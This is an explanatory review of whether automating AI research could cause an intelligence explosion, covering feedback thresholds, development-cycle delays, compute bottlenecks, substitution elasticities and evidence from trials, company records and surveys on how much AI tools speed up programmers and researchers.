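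Full automation doesn't guarantee runaway growth if r is below 1. Trammell and Korinek consider a whole economy in which machines do all the research but people are still needed for production. They use a value for r of about one third, taken from Bloom and colleagues. Technology grows at a third of the rate of population growth before automation and at half of it afterwards, with a temporary period of much faster growth while machines move into research. They suggest that AI might also raise r, for instance because companies can run copies of their best researcher, whereas a growing human workforce has to draw on less able people.

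As Forethought points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions*, if A measures computational efficiency, the model describes an explosion in the amount of AI labour, with each worker no more intelligent than before. The estimate is cautious in that respect, since AI systems could also work on making their successors more intelligent. But even unlimited AI labour at the current level of intelligence might do poorly on problems whose answers can't be checked automatically.

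*From Grind to Grasp* (Sunehag, 2026) uses a stricter definition of recursive self-improvement, in which each system must help produce a successor that can make a comparable further improvement with less work, and this must continue from one system to the next. If work means computation and the supply of computing is fixed, doublings that take less time also take less work, so the definition matches the threshold of r above 1. If the supply is growing, for example because a company keeps buying chips, progress can accelerate in calendar time even though each improvement takes more computation than the last. Such progress would not meet Sunehag's criterion.

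### How long does each round take?

The equations so far assume that an improvement starts to help research immediately. In practice, someone has to test it, train a new system with it and put that system to work. Forethought calls the length of this cycle the "generation time" and shows that it determines how explosive growth can become.

Suppose A starts at 1 and grows at a rate equal to A, so that a system twice as good improves twice as fast in percentage terms. If feedback is continuous, A reaches infinity after one year. If each system instead takes a year to build its successor, A goes from 1 to 2, then to 6, 42 and 1,806. This is still far faster than exponential growth, but A stays finite in every year because there have been only finitely many rounds, each with a finite gain.

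Forethought's general result is that A can reach infinity by a fixed date only if infinitely many rounds fit in before that date. The generation time must therefore shrink towards zero fast enough to keep the total length of the rounds finite. Rounds lasting one year, half a year, a third of a year, a quarter and so on don't shrink fast enough, because their total length has no limit. If the first round takes a year and each later round takes half as long as the one before, infinitely many fit into two years, and even a constant gain per round is enough for A to exceed any limit within that time.

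Nobody expects a physical quantity like computing efficiency to become infinite, but the result shows what limits the acceleration before then. If the generation time can't fall below some minimum and each round improves AI by a constant factor, the growth rate stops rising and growth becomes exponential again. With a minimum of one month and a doubling in each round, AI would improve about 4,000-fold a year. Forethought finds this sequence plausible: exponential growth at human speed, faster-than-exponential growth as AI takes over the research, exponential growth at machine speed, and finally a plateau.

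The minimum length of a round of improvement depends on what AI is improving. Forethought estimates seconds for the surrounding programs that help a model use tools, months for pre-training and decades for a successor to extreme ultraviolet lithography. The shortest loops probably can't run for long on their own, because improving the surrounding programs doesn't change the model itself.

Eth and Davidson are more optimistic about shortening the long rounds. If better methods make training 30 times as efficient, a company could use a factor of 3 to cut a two-month training run to 20 days and the remaining factor of 10 to train a more capable model. Repeating this would make each round shorter than the last, so they expect retraining to delay an explosion rather than prevent it. Forethought thinks training runs would stop getting shorter at some minimum length. Both positions are compatible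 with shrinking training times in the first few rounds, which could already bring a great deal of progress.

A rising growth rate also isn't evidence that progress will reach infinity by some date. If a measure of AI grew by 10% one month, 20% the next, 30% the month after, and so on, it would accelerate forever without ever reaching infinity. Forethought concludes that measurements over a limited period can neither confirm nor rule out an explosion unless one assumes a particular equation. The measurements can still be evidence either way. AI research could become dangerously fast without an explosion, since a constant tenfold speed-up would fit a decade of progress into every year.

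### Gains that get lost or delayed on the way

In *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement*, Burtsev (2026) builds the delay into the growth equation and finds the same threshold. Burtsev divides the strength of the feedback by the rate at which research gets harder and calls the result the recursive reproduction number, by analogy with epidemics. If difficulty rises as in the standard model, this number equals r × θ. Small gains grow from one development cycle to the next if the number is above 1 and fade if it is below 1.

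Burtsev also splits the feedback into what better AI could contribute to research and the fraction of that contribution that survives testing, training and deployment. In the worked example, AI could contribute enough for a θ of 0.83, the runaway value, but only half of the gain gets through review and testing. The effective θ is then 0.42, so the growth rate doubles and then stays constant. A company could therefore strengthen the loop considerably without a better model, by checking and using its AI's work more efficiently.

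Delay limits how fast gains can grow once the loop has crossed the threshold, but it doesn't change the threshold itself. With a reproduction number of 1.2 and a delay of six months, a small gain can grow by at most 20% every six months, or 44% a year, no matter how many researchers or chips the company adds. Near the threshold, gains grow so slowly that observers might not notice the change. A company can also progress very fast below the threshold by spending more. Burtsev therefore regards rapid progress as neither necessary nor sufficient evidence that the loop has become self-amplifying.

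The loop can also fall back below the threshold. Burtsev simulates research that becomes ever harder as AI approaches the limits of current methods, on a capability scale where 0 is today's level and 1 is that limit. The simulations use a delay of six months and differ only in how strongly AI helps research. The peak values of the reproduction number below follow from Burtsev's formula:

| Peak reproduction number | Years to reach 0.5 | Years from 0.5 to 0.8 |
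|---|---|---|
| 0 (no feedback) | 24.0 | 72.0 |
| 0.2 | 21.4 | 52.8 |
| 1.06 | 12.9 | 11.8 |
| 2.1 | 8.4 | 2.7 |
| 5.3 | 4.5 | 0.45 |

Burtsev chose the 24-year baseline to fit expert surveys about human-level AI. The feedback strengths were chosen to illustrate different outcomes, since nobody has measured them directly. The dates are therefore not forecasts, but they show how the strength of the feedback affects the pace of progress. Feedback well below the threshold still saves about 20 years on the way from 0.5 to 0.8, and feedback that briefly rises just above the threshold shortens that stretch to less than 12 years. Stronger feedback shortens the later stretch much more than the earlier one. A breakthrough that moves the limit outwards could start the process again.

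Companies also learn from one another, so the loop may be stronger across the industry than within any single company. Suppose two companies each have a reproduction number of 0.7 from their own work, and each gains another 0.4 from the other's published research and tools. Either company's gains would fade if it worked alone, but together the two have a reproduction number of 1.1, so gains grow. Estimates based on one company's internal data can miss this effect.

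### Slower loops through chips and revenue

Better chips, like better software, make it possible to run more AI researchers. If AI helps to design chips that do twice as much computing, a company that replaces its old chips can run twice as many copies of the same system. Returns to chip research have been high. The chip trend in the last section corresponds to an r of about 5, although Trammell and Korinek caution that some of the progress may have come from research in other industries. With fully automated research, chip improvement could therefore pass the threshold more easily than software improvement.

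Chips are slower because every improvement has to pass through a factory. AI can design a better chip for an existing manufacturing process, but someone still has to make and install the chips before they can run more AI researchers. A new manufacturing process takes much longer. With delays this long, a loop can easily pass the threshold and still contribute little for years. Suppose that a trip around the chip loop takes ten years and multiplies a gain by 5. By Burtsev's rule for delays, the gain then grows by about 17% a year, compared with 44% for the software loop that multiplies a gain by only 1.2 every six months.

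AI could also help produce more chips of the same design. This loop needs no new discoveries, so the growing difficulty of research doesn't slow it down. Trammell and Korinek show that if machines could do all the work of building more machines, output would grow exponentially even with no technological progress. The pace would depend on how many machines one machine can build in a year. But the work is physical, and AI research can become fully automated long before mining, construction and chip manufacturing do. Power supplies, cooling and data centres also take time to build. In Burtsev's simulations, software can improve rapidly while a shortage of infrastructure keeps companies from running the systems it makes possible.

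Chip production is already growing fast without full automation. Trammell and Korinek calculate that if AI were as efficient as the human brain, the Nvidia chips that existed in early 2026 could run about 10 million virtual researchers, roughly as many as there are human researchers. That capacity has doubled about every ten months for six years. Automating research could therefore produce a large temporary jump in research input even if the chip loop never became explosive.

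In another feedback loop, better AI earns more revenue, which pays for more computing and staff, and these produce better AI. Trammell and Korinek model a similar loop for an entire economy, where better technology raises output, some of the output becomes new machines, and the machines do research. If capital, including machines, earns a third of all income, reinvestment multiplies capital by 2.8 each time technology doubles. A runaway then requires research returns above two thirds, rather than the returns above 1 needed with a fixed stock of machines.

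The loops also strengthen one another. Suppose each doubling of software in the worked example brings in enough revenue to raise research input by 15%, which adds 0.2 to θ. This would raise growth from 0.48 to 0.63 on its own, but from 0.96 to about 1.85 when added to a software loop with a θ of 0.42. The full effect would take years, because customers have to adopt the better systems and the company then has to use the income to get data centres running. Investors can shorten the wait by paying for data centres before the revenue exists, but the loop then depends on their expectations as well as on the technology.

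The revenue loop also makes n harder to interpret. If sales of earlier AI systems paid for part of the 0.4 growth in research input, that part belongs in θ, and n, the growth that would happen without better AI, is smaller than 0.4. Leaving n at 0.4 and adding a revenue loop would count the revenue-funded growth twice.

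## Why does faster programming yield a smaller gain in research?

Faster programming raises only part of the total research input that drives the feedback loop. Researchers do more than write code, they need computing power to test their ideas, and better algorithms are only one reason that AI improves. Each of these limits reduces the gain further. Under the assumptions worked through below, making programming ten times as fast speeds up AI progress by between 7% and 25%.

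### Coding is part of the job

Suppose a researcher spends 30% of her time writing code and AI makes her ten times as fast at it. A project that used to take 100 hours still needs 70 hours of other work, but only 3 hours of coding instead of 30. It now takes 73 hours, so she works about 1.37 times as fast. Even if coding took no time, she would work only 1.43 times as fast. If coding had taken half her time, the tenfold speed-up would make her 1.8 times as fast, and if it had taken 90%, 5.3 times.

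Estimates of that share differ. For *Automation of AI R&D*, Owen (2024) interviewed eight AI researchers and engineers, who expected coding and debugging to be the easiest parts of their work to automate, and choosing research directions and interpreting results to be the hardest. Choosing a direction takes relatively little time, but a project's success depends on it. One participant called a productivity gain of 20% to 50% extremely optimistic. Two others expected that within five years AI agents would turn a written description of an experiment into working code, which could automate half of their work or more. Their forecast has held up better than the first participant's. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) reports that some research staff at leading companies now delegate all of their coding.

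The calculation above assumes that every project needs code and other work in the same proportions. In practice, when code becomes cheap, researchers use more of it, for example by running extra comparisons. Economists often represent this with a Cobb-Douglas production function, which raises each input to a power and multiplies the results. Here the powers are the shares of time that each activity took before AI:

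research output = code^0.3 × other work^0.7

If the researcher writes ten times as much code and does the same amount of other work, her output rises by a factor of 10^0.3 ≈ 2.0. That is more than 1.4 but far below ten, because each extra piece of code adds less to her output than the one before.

### What eight times as much code implies

Anthropic has reported that its contributors added eight times as much code per day to the company's shared code in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2021 to 2024. In a July 2026 note, Thomas Kwa of METR infers that AI coding agents have probably made the company's researchers more than twice as productive, with a central estimate of about 2.5 times.

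Kwa assumes that coding took half of researchers' time before AI, that AI speeds up nothing else, that a line of code is worth as much as before, and that researchers divide their time to make the most progress. The Cobb-Douglas formula then gives an uplift of 8^0.5 ≈ 2.8. He chose one half because it was roughly the median of what people he asked found reasonable, and he says a fuller analysis should vary it. The uplift would be 1.9 with a share of 30% and 4.3 with a share of 70%.

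The result depends surprisingly little on how well code can substitute for other work. If it substitutes poorly, researchers spend less of their time coding and more on whatever is holding them up. To produce eight times as much code in less time, they must code far more than eight times as fast, which frees up many hours. In one such case, Kwa calculates that they code 23 times as fast, spend only 17% of their time on it, and have an uplift of 2.75. If code substitutes well, they spend most of their time coding, so they need to be only about five times as fast to produce that much code, and the uplift is 2.9. The differences in coding speed and time spent coding nearly cancel, but Kwa shows that this is a coincidence specific to an eightfold increase in code.

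If researchers needed code and other work in fixed proportions, an eightfold rise in code would be impossible. With coding taking half their time, even instantaneous coding would let them finish only twice as many projects, using twice as much code. So either the extra code is useful in new ways, or much of it adds little.

Kwa takes seriously the possibility that AI makes code wordier. In a METR trial from early 2025, developers wrote between 1.2 and 2.6 times as many lines when they could use AI. If Anthropic's code is wordier by the middle estimate of 1.83, the eightfold rise in lines of code shrinks to 4.4. The uplift falls to between 1.8 and 2.1 after also accounting for AI speeding up unimportant code more than important code. People also write programs they would never have bothered to write by hand, and some may spend more time coding because it has become more fun.

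Others at METR disagree with Kwa's conclusion. Nate Rush finds a twofold uplift plausible but thinks Kwa infers too much from a single metric. Rush estimates that the real increase is closer to 2.5-fold if AI-written code is 1.5 times as wordy and about half of it has very little value. Kwa's formula then gives an uplift of about 1.6. Rush also has doubts about who counts as a contributor. The dispute is mostly about what the eightfold figure measures, and Anthropic could resolve some of it by examining the code. Surveys and trials of developers avoid the problem of counting lines but have other problems.

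### Research judgement

Faster coding leaves people with the rest of the research, including deciding what to investigate and when to give up. Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, tested whether AI agents could do that part too. In what they call a "shadow evaluation", they gave an agent the central question of a finished but unpublished paper and asked the paper's authors to grade the result as they would a conference submission. The agent couldn't find the answer online, and the graders had spent months on the question.

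They used two papers submitted to NeurIPS 2026, a leading machine-learning conference. One was about the personas that language models adopt and how far people can control them. The other was about detecting when a model for analysing tables is given data unlike what it was built for. Each agent ran on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 and had six days, $3,000 to spend on the model, separate credits for chips to run experiments, and full web access.

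The authors rejected both of the resulting papers, scoring the one on personas 2 out of 6 and the one on tables 1 out of 6. The agents had reviewed the literature, repaired faulty rented machines and run hundreds of experiments, so engineering was not the problem. Nine of the eleven collaborators who predicted how the agents would fail had expected errors that the agents couldn't fix.

The agents' first hypotheses were also reasonable, and the authors recognised some of their own early ideas in them. But the agents dropped these ideas after small tests on artificial or hand-picked data. The agent working on personas had planned 42 hours of exploration but settled on a method after five. The other agent tried a few ways of detecting unfamiliar data, and when they failed, it wrote a paper concluding that no such method would work. Both agents left more than half of their model budget unspent.

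AI reviewers had pointed out many of the same flaws as the human graders, but the agents responded by adding caveats rather than starting again. Kirgis and colleagues suggest that developers could use such reviews to train better research agents, but they had only two papers, both bad, so they can't tell whether the reviewers would recognise a good one. They also repeated the experiment on tables with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which spent its $3,000 in just over two days and made most of the same mistakes.

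Two cases can show that capable engineering agents sometimes fail for lack of judgement, but not how often. The graders knew that AI had written the papers, and some of the core team, as they disclose, are known for doubting that runaway self-improvement is imminent. The team couldn't test Anthropic's strongest model because the company had limited the model's abilities in AI research. Nobody outside the AI companies knows how much of their progress depends on open-ended questions like these rather than on raising a measured score, which agents do well.

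The agents in the experiment also worked alone. A researcher who chose the direction and sent weak drafts back might gain a lot from the same agents. The results are therefore stronger evidence against full automation by mid-2026 models than against a large labour uplift. AI systems sometimes beat experts at picking the better of two research ideas, but that is a narrower skill than noticing that a project needs a new idea. Chan, Winter and colleagues note that even the newer GPT-6 fails some of OpenAI's research debugging tasks that experienced people can complete in hours or days.

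How long judgement holds research back depends on how quickly AI takes over the remaining human tasks. *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (2026) treats the speed of this takeover separately from the amount of work each chip can do. In its model, better technology makes AI researchers cheaper to run and also shrinks the share of tasks that only people can do. Cheaper AI labour alone can't remove the bottleneck, because extra work on automated tasks is a poor substitute for work on the tasks that still need people.

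### Research needs experiments as well as labour

If labour and experiment compute count equally, the Cobb-Douglas formula is

research input = labour^0.5 × experiment compute^0.5.

Four times the labour with the same compute then doubles research input, and sixteen times the labour quadruples it. Redwood Research's exponent of 0.55 for labour comes from the same kind of formula. Kwa uses this exponent to reconcile his estimate with Anthropic's statement in April 2026 that AI was well short of doubling the company's pace of progress. A labour uplift of 2.8 makes research only about 1.8 times as fast, and doubling the speed of research would take an uplift of 3.5.

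Labour's exponent may be less than one half. In a competitive market, each exponent should equal that input's share of research spending. Ho and Whitfill, writing for Epoch AI, put compute at roughly two thirds of OpenAI's research spending, which leaves one third for labour. Four times the labour would then multiply research input by only 4^(1/3) ≈ 1.6.

This weakens the feedback loop even after full automation. Doubling software efficiency still doubles the number of AI researchers a company can run, but it raises research input by only 26%. In the notation of the previous section, θ falls from 1 to one third, so a software explosion needs returns to research above 3 instead of 1. Ho and Whitfill's central estimates of those returns in three fields of AI are between 1.2 and 1.9.

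Labour and compute may also be worse substitutes than Cobb-Douglas implies. A more general formula, known as CES production (for "constant elasticity of substitution"), allows for this:

research input = (½ × labour^ρ + ½ × compute^ρ)^(1/ρ)

The elasticity of substitution, σ = 1/(1 − ρ), measures how easily one input can replace the other. When σ is above 1, enough labour can make up for any shortage of compute. As σ approaches 1, the formula turns into Cobb-Douglas. When σ is below 1, research input has a ceiling that no amount of labour can lift. With compute fixed, research input rises as follows:

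| Elasticity (σ) | 4 times the labour | 100 times | 10,000 times | Unlimited labour |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (Cobb-Douglas) | 2.0 | 10 | 100 | no ceiling |
| 0.83 | 1.9 | 6.0 | 15 | 32 |
| 0.71 | 1.8 | 3.9 | 5.3 | 5.7 |
| 0.5 | 1.6 | 2.0 | 2.0 | 2 |

The elasticity of substitution between labour and compute makes little difference when labour increases fourfold, but a very large difference once a company can run millions of AI researchers. Experience with today's tools is therefore weak evidence about whether a shortage of compute would later stop an intelligence explosion.

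### Would a shortage of compute prevent a software explosion?

Epoch AI's *Most AI value will come from broad automation, not from R&D* argues that faster programming would probably yield a smaller gain in research, because researchers need data from experiments as well as ideas. AI that improves only its own software would eventually have to wait for more chips. Of the kinds of software Epoch AI has studied, AI has had the fastest growth in experiment compute and the fastest progress, each about three- to fourfold a year, which suggests that experiments matter. One estimate of the elasticity of substitution between labour and capital in American manufacturing is 0.7, and Epoch AI calculates that a value this low in AI research would end an explosion before software became ten times as efficient. It adds that earlier automation of programming brought only marginal benefits to research. Epoch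 AI admits that the evidence is poor and that it knows of no good estimate of the elasticity for AI research itself.

Tom Davidson replies in Forethought's *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent a Software Intelligence Explosion?* (2025) that estimates from manufacturing are a weak guide. They typically come from settings where the ratio of labour to capital varies only about twofold, whereas an explosion would change it by several orders of magnitude. They measure the effect of more workers, not of smarter or faster ones. Estimates over longer periods also tend to be higher, perhaps because firms have time to reorganise around whichever input has become plentiful. Fast-thinking AI systems might reorganise in days.

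Davidson also finds the implied ceilings on the speed of progress implausible. An elasticity of about 0.7 would mean that unlimited superintelligent researchers could make software progress only about six times as fast as today. He thinks they could speed it up more than that, for instance by stopping unpromising experiments early and optimising every part of the software. This is a judgement based partly on conversations with AI researchers, and he allows that a sceptic could accept the low ceiling.

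The main disagreement is over how large the experiments have to be. As Eth and Davidson point out, more efficient software lets the same chips run more experiments. This doesn't help if useful experiments must be nearly as large as the biggest training runs, because those runs use the more efficient algorithms too. Davidson answers that training runs have grown much faster than the world's supply of AI chips for ten years, so the number of near-frontier experiments that researchers could run has fallen, yet algorithmic progress hasn't slowed. That is good evidence that researchers can learn from relatively small experiments. But researchers had more computing power every year, so this record doesn't show how well they would do if the supply stopped growing.

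Davidson concludes that the elasticity is probably between 0.83 and 1, in which case compute would limit an explosion only in its later stages. He gives a 10% to 40% chance that effective training compute will grow at least 100,000-fold within a year without new hardware.

Whitfill and Wu (2025), in *Will Compute Bottlenecks Prevent an Intelligence Explosion?*, tried to estimate the elasticity for AI research directly, using data on OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek from 2014 to 2024. Computing became much cheaper relative to salaries in that period. If companies respond by buying a lot more compute per employee, compute and employees are good substitutes. They estimate an elasticity of 2.58, which is high enough for an explosion to be possible.

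They then assume that what matters is the number of experiments a company can run at the scale of its largest models. These models grew so quickly that each experiment became more expensive even as computing became cheaper. Under this assumption, the estimated elasticity drops to −0.10. This elasticity can't be negative, but the estimate is statistically indistinguishable from zero. An elasticity of zero would mean that extra labour is useless without extra experiments.

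Neither estimate is strong evidence. There are only 27 observations, each for one company in one year. Whitfill and Wu also had no figures for research compute, so they assumed it was always a third of training compute, based on a report about OpenAI in 2024. The exact fraction doesn't affect the results, but any change in it over time would. The second estimate is especially sensitive to this assumption, because a constant fraction means that the number of frontier-scale experiments never changed. Chan, Winter and colleagues call the evidence on compute mixed because nobody knows whether experiments must keep growing with the largest training runs.

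Ho and Whitfill think further analysis of existing data would reveal little more and experiments would be more informative. One experiment would give researchers randomly chosen compute budgets and compare how much they improve the software. Another would test whether algorithms that work in small training runs also work in large ones. Few organisations could afford to run such experiments at the frontier.

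*The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues, 2026) suggests that AI companies randomly vary both labour and compute between teams. A cheaper version would use AI labour instead of people. The cheapest option would be to ask managers how much more progress they would make with twice the researchers, twice the compute, or both. But doubling may be too small a change to show how easily labour can replace compute. If the two count equally, doubling only the researchers would raise research input by 41% under Cobb-Douglas and by 33% with an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, and few managers could tell these apart. With ten times the researchers, research input would be 3.2 times as large under Cobb-Douglas and 1.8 times as large with the lower elasticity.

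### Agents use computing power too

So far experiment compute has stayed fixed while AI raised labour. But AI agents run on chips, some of which could have run experiments instead. Cunningham and colleagues quote a July 2026 announcement by OpenAI that the share of its research compute spent running coding models internally had grown 100-fold in six months. Since the share can't exceed 100%, it must have started at 1% or less. OpenAI's statement doesn't give the resulting share.

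Suppose a company takes a fifth of its experiment compute to run agents. If labour and compute count equally, the agents must raise labour by 25% to make up for the lost experiments. If they raise it fourfold, research input grows by a factor of √(4 × 0.8) ≈ 1.8 instead of 2. With an elasticity of substitution of 0.5, it grows by a factor of 1.3 instead of 1.6. Agents that run many experiments would make the compute shortage worse, as some researchers Owen interviewed expected. Agents could also relieve it by finding bugs before an expensive run starts, but they would need to manage resources better than the agents in the shadow evaluations did.

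### From better algorithms to more capable AI

Cunningham and colleagues collect estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 3- to 10-fold a year, while training compute has grown four- to fivefold a year. Measured in doublings, algorithmic progress accounts for about 40% to 60% of the growth in effective compute, somewhat less than the two thirds that Redwood Research assumes. Faster research doesn't change the rest, which comes from growth in training compute.

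The whole chain can now be worked out for the researcher who spends 30% of her time coding, and for Kwa's central estimate. Labour and experiment compute count equally here, and agents take nothing from experiments:

| | Coding 10 times as fast, fixed mix of work | Coding 10 times as fast, more code per project | Kwa's central estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour uplift | 1.4 | 2.0 | 2.5 |
| Speed of algorithmic progress | 1.17 | 1.41 | 1.58 |
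| Speed of AI progress, if algorithms supply 40% | 1.07 | 1.17 | 1.23 |
| Speed of AI progress, if algorithms supply 60% | 1.10 | 1.25 | 1.35 |

These speeds apply when the tools first arrive, before harder problems slow research down again. On the same assumptions, AI progress would double only if researchers became about 7 to 12 times as productive.

The gain shrinks further if AI improves some algorithms and not others. Suppose two processes each use half the computing in a training run. If AI made one of them infinitely efficient, the run would still need half as much computing as before. Some algorithms are also close to their limits. A program that already uses 50% of a chip's capacity can at most double in speed. Cunningham and colleagues expect AI to help most where checking results takes few resources, such as making models run more efficiently, and less with new model designs. Progress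 could then come in spurts, each ending when the algorithms that AI can't yet improve become the bottleneck.

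## How much do AI tools raise the output of programmers and researchers?

The calculations so far start from an assumed gain in people's output. To measure that gain, researchers have run randomised trials, compared developers' output before and after they started using AI, and asked people how much it helps them. People's own estimates tend to be higher than the trial results, partly because most of the trials took place in 2024 or earlier and most of the surveys came later, when AI was better.

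### Randomised trials

Early trials timed programmers on tasks created for the experiment. Paradis, Grey and colleagues (2024), in *How much does AI impact development speed?*, timed 96 Google engineers on one complex programming task and estimated that AI features cut the time by about 21%, with a wide margin of error. An earlier trial by Peng and colleagues found that programmers wrote a simple web server 56% faster with AI. Most programming work is unlike that small, self-contained task, and the AI models' training data probably included many similar examples.

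For *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025) at METR recruited 16 programmers to test AI on work they actually had to do. The programmers had worked on their open-source projects for five years on average. The projects were large, typically with about a million lines of code, and had strict standards. Each developer listed real tasks, such as bugs to fix, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then determined whether they could use AI for that task. The 246 tasks took two hours on average. Developers who could use AI mostly chose Cursor, a code editor with built-in AI, and the Claude models of early 2025.

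Tasks took 19% longer when developers could use AI, with a confidence interval from 2% to 39%. The developers had expected AI to cut the time by 24%, and after the trial they still believed it had cut the time by 20%. They had recorded the time for each task themselves, so their mistake was about how long the work would have taken without AI. Experts in economics and machine learning, who knew the trial's design, had predicted time savings of 39% and 38% respectively.

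Because developers defined the tasks before the coin flip, they couldn't make AI look useful by writing longer code or splitting their work into smaller pieces. But the study had only 16 developers, who knew their projects unusually well, and only 44% of them had used Cursor before. Becker and colleagues warned that the result didn't show that AI was useless in other settings or that later models would also slow people down. The slowdown is now out of date, but the developers' mistaken belief still matters because much of the later evidence consists of people's estimates of the same kind.

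METR started a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who worked on more than 800 tasks. METR (2026) estimated that AI cut the time by 18% for the original developers and by 4% for the new ones, making them about 1.22 and 1.04 times as fast. Both confidence intervals include zero effect, and METR considers the data unreliable because so many developers no longer wanted to work without AI.

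Some developers refused to take part because they would have had to do half their work without AI. Among those who took part, 30% to 50% said they had held back some tasks for the same reason. One avoided submitting tasks that AI could finish in two hours but would otherwise take 20. Withholding such tasks makes the trial understate how much time AI saves. Suppose a developer has ten tasks that each take two hours without AI. AI halves the time for four of them and makes no difference to the other six, so it saves 4 hours out of 20, or 20%. If she withholds two of the four tasks where AI helps, the measured saving falls to 2 hours out of 16, or 12.5%, and if she withholds all four, it falls to zero.

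METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made developers less willing to work without AI. Some ran an AI agent on one task while working on another, and then found it hard to say how long each had taken. METR concluded that AI probably sped developers up more in early 2026 than a year before, but that its data were only very weak evidence of how much. An outside reanalysis, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, tried to correct for the missing developers and tasks. Using assumptions that deliberately favoured a large effect, it estimated a speedup of 20%, compared with 6% for METR's data as a whole.

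Better AI makes this kind of trial harder to run, because the people who gain the most from AI are the least willing to work without it. METR is considering shorter trials with higher pay, or randomly assigning each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. The second design would stop developers from choosing which tasks to include, but even fewer of them might agree to take part.

### A company that set out to double its output

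Company records avoid this problem, since nobody has to give up AI, but they make it harder to separate the effect of AI from other changes at the company. In June 2025, the chief technology officer of a medium-sized software company told its engineers to double their productivity within a year by using AI. The measure was the number of pull requests merged per engineer each month. A pull request is a proposed change to shared code, which colleagues can review before they merge it into the main version. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) analysed the records of 802 developers and 196,212 pull requests from January 2024 to April 2026.

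Active developers made an average of 21.2 pull requests a month in early 2025 and 44.3 in April 2026, 2.09 times as many. To find out how much of this increase came from AI, He et al. compared each developer's output before and after they started using AI. To account for trends that affected everyone, they used coworkers whose AI use hadn't changed as a comparison group. Their preferred estimate is that AI multiplied output by 1.46. Developers gained about 12% when they started using AI, and the rest built up as they used it more.

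This estimate could be too low or too high. The method removes every change shared by all developers, which might include gains from better AI models. But developers chose how much to use AI, and some may have used it more because they had more code to write. Two methods that compare people only with colleagues who had not yet adopted AI give gains of about 14% and 18%, neither statistically significant at the usual 5% level. He and colleagues think these methods understate the effect because they count a steep rise across the company in early 2026 as part of the general trend.

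Engineers can also meet a numerical target without doing more work, for instance by splitting one change into three. He and colleagues found little sign of this. The median pull request grew from 35 lines to 61, and output barely changed when the target was announced. Developers worked about one more day a month, which explains at most a fifth of the gain. They made more than twice as many pull requests for new features and for bug fixes, although some of the bugs may have come from AI-written code. These measurements don't show how valuable the additional code was.

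The gain in developers' output was 44% in projects the company had started since 2022 but only 12% in older ones, and the smaller gain was not statistically distinguishable from zero. The newer projects also used more modern technology, so age may not be the only cause. Still, the difference may help explain why METR's first trial, which took place in large, mature projects, found no benefit.

The company's spending on Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, rose from $42 to $856 per developer per month between July 2025 and April 2026. Pull requests per developer rose only 1.7-fold, so the AI cost per pull request increased about twelvefold, to roughly $19, which is still small next to an engineer's salary. With more code to review, each human reviewer had to handle twice as many pull requests. The share of pull requests that people reviewed fell from 89% before the change to 68% at the end,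 while the share that AI reviewed rose from 19% to 84%. The share of changes that developers had to undo didn't rise, which is evidence against a sudden fall in quality, but problems such as code that is hard to maintain might take longer to appear.

The company paid for unlimited use of AI tools and encouraged its engineers to experiment with them, so he and his colleagues treat its gains as an upper bound rather than a typical result. This support for AI use also makes the company more like an AI company than most software companies are.

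### From writing code to releasing software

Merging a pull request still doesn't put software in front of users. Demirer, Musolff and Yang (2026), in *Writing Code vs. Shipping Code*, measured output at several stages for more than 100,000 developers on GitHub, a website where programmers store and share code. They studied three kinds of AI tool: autocomplete, which suggests code as a developer types; agents that write code alongside the developer; and agents that work on a task unattended. They matched each developer who adopted a tool with a similarly active one from the same week a year earlier, when AI was less common. Developers who adopted all three kinds of tool increased their output as follows:

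| Measure of output | Multiple of output without AI |
|---|---|
| Lines of code | 17.3 |
| Files changed | 3.9 |
| Commits (sets of changes saved together) | 2.8 |
| Pull requests | 2.5 |
| Projects worked on | 1.5 |
| Releases of finished versions | 1.3 |

Commits rose by 180% but releases by only 30%. Each generation of tools has increased the amount of coding more than the number of releases, though by different amounts. Autocomplete, for instance, more than tripled the lines of code that developers wrote but raised releases by only 10%.

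Demirer and colleagues attribute this to the human work that each stage adds, such as reviewing changes and deciding what to release. Extra code substitutes poorly for that work. They estimate an elasticity of substitution of 0.25, lower than any value in the previous section's table. If code and human work have equal weight in that section's CES formula, even unlimited code raises the next stage's output by only 26%. The gain can be larger if AI also takes over some of the later work, as the newer agents appear to do.

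The gap shows that lines of code and commits are poor measures of finished output. But releases may understate the gain. Pull requests rose 2.5-fold and releases 1.3-fold, so developers now make almost twice as many pull requests per release. If the extra pull requests add useful features, each release is worth more than before.

Data from four large app marketplaces suggest that much of the additional software has had little value so far. More new apps have appeared since mid-2025, with a sharp rise on Apple's App Store and the Chrome Web Store. But total use of new apps in their first three months didn't rise on any of the four, and a larger share of them failed to find even a modest audience. Demirer and colleagues can't tell whether the additional apps are of low quality or people need more time to discover them. Their data also don't cover software that companies write for their own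 use.

AI companies write a lot of such software. A researcher who tests a new training method needs a reliable result but doesn't have to find customers for the code, so they avoid some of the stages that held back app developers. The 30% figure therefore doesn't apply to AI research, where the need for experiments and judgement limits the gain instead.

### What technical workers report

Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, and 129 academics and doctoral students, about how AI affected both the speed and the value of their work. The two can differ because people may use AI for quick tasks that matter little. The median respondent reported working three times as fast with AI. METR asked about value in three ways, and the median answers ranged from 1.4 to 2 times as much value with AI.

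One of these questions asked how many months people would have needed, without AI, to produce work as valuable as last month's. Another asked how many copies of themselves working without AI their team would have to hire to replace them. A third asked what fraction of last month's value they could have produced without AI. METR designed the first and third questions to give roughly equivalent answers, but the answers differed, so the wording evidently affects the result.

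On one of the measures, the median respondent recalled a gain in value of 1.3 times in March 2025, reported 2 times for March 2026 and expected 2.5 times for March 2027. March 2025 falls within the period of METR's first trial, in which AI slowed developers down, though the two groups did different work. By these answers, the gain grew by 54% in the first year and would grow by 25% in the second. If that growth keeps slowing, AI will contribute less to the growth of research input each year.

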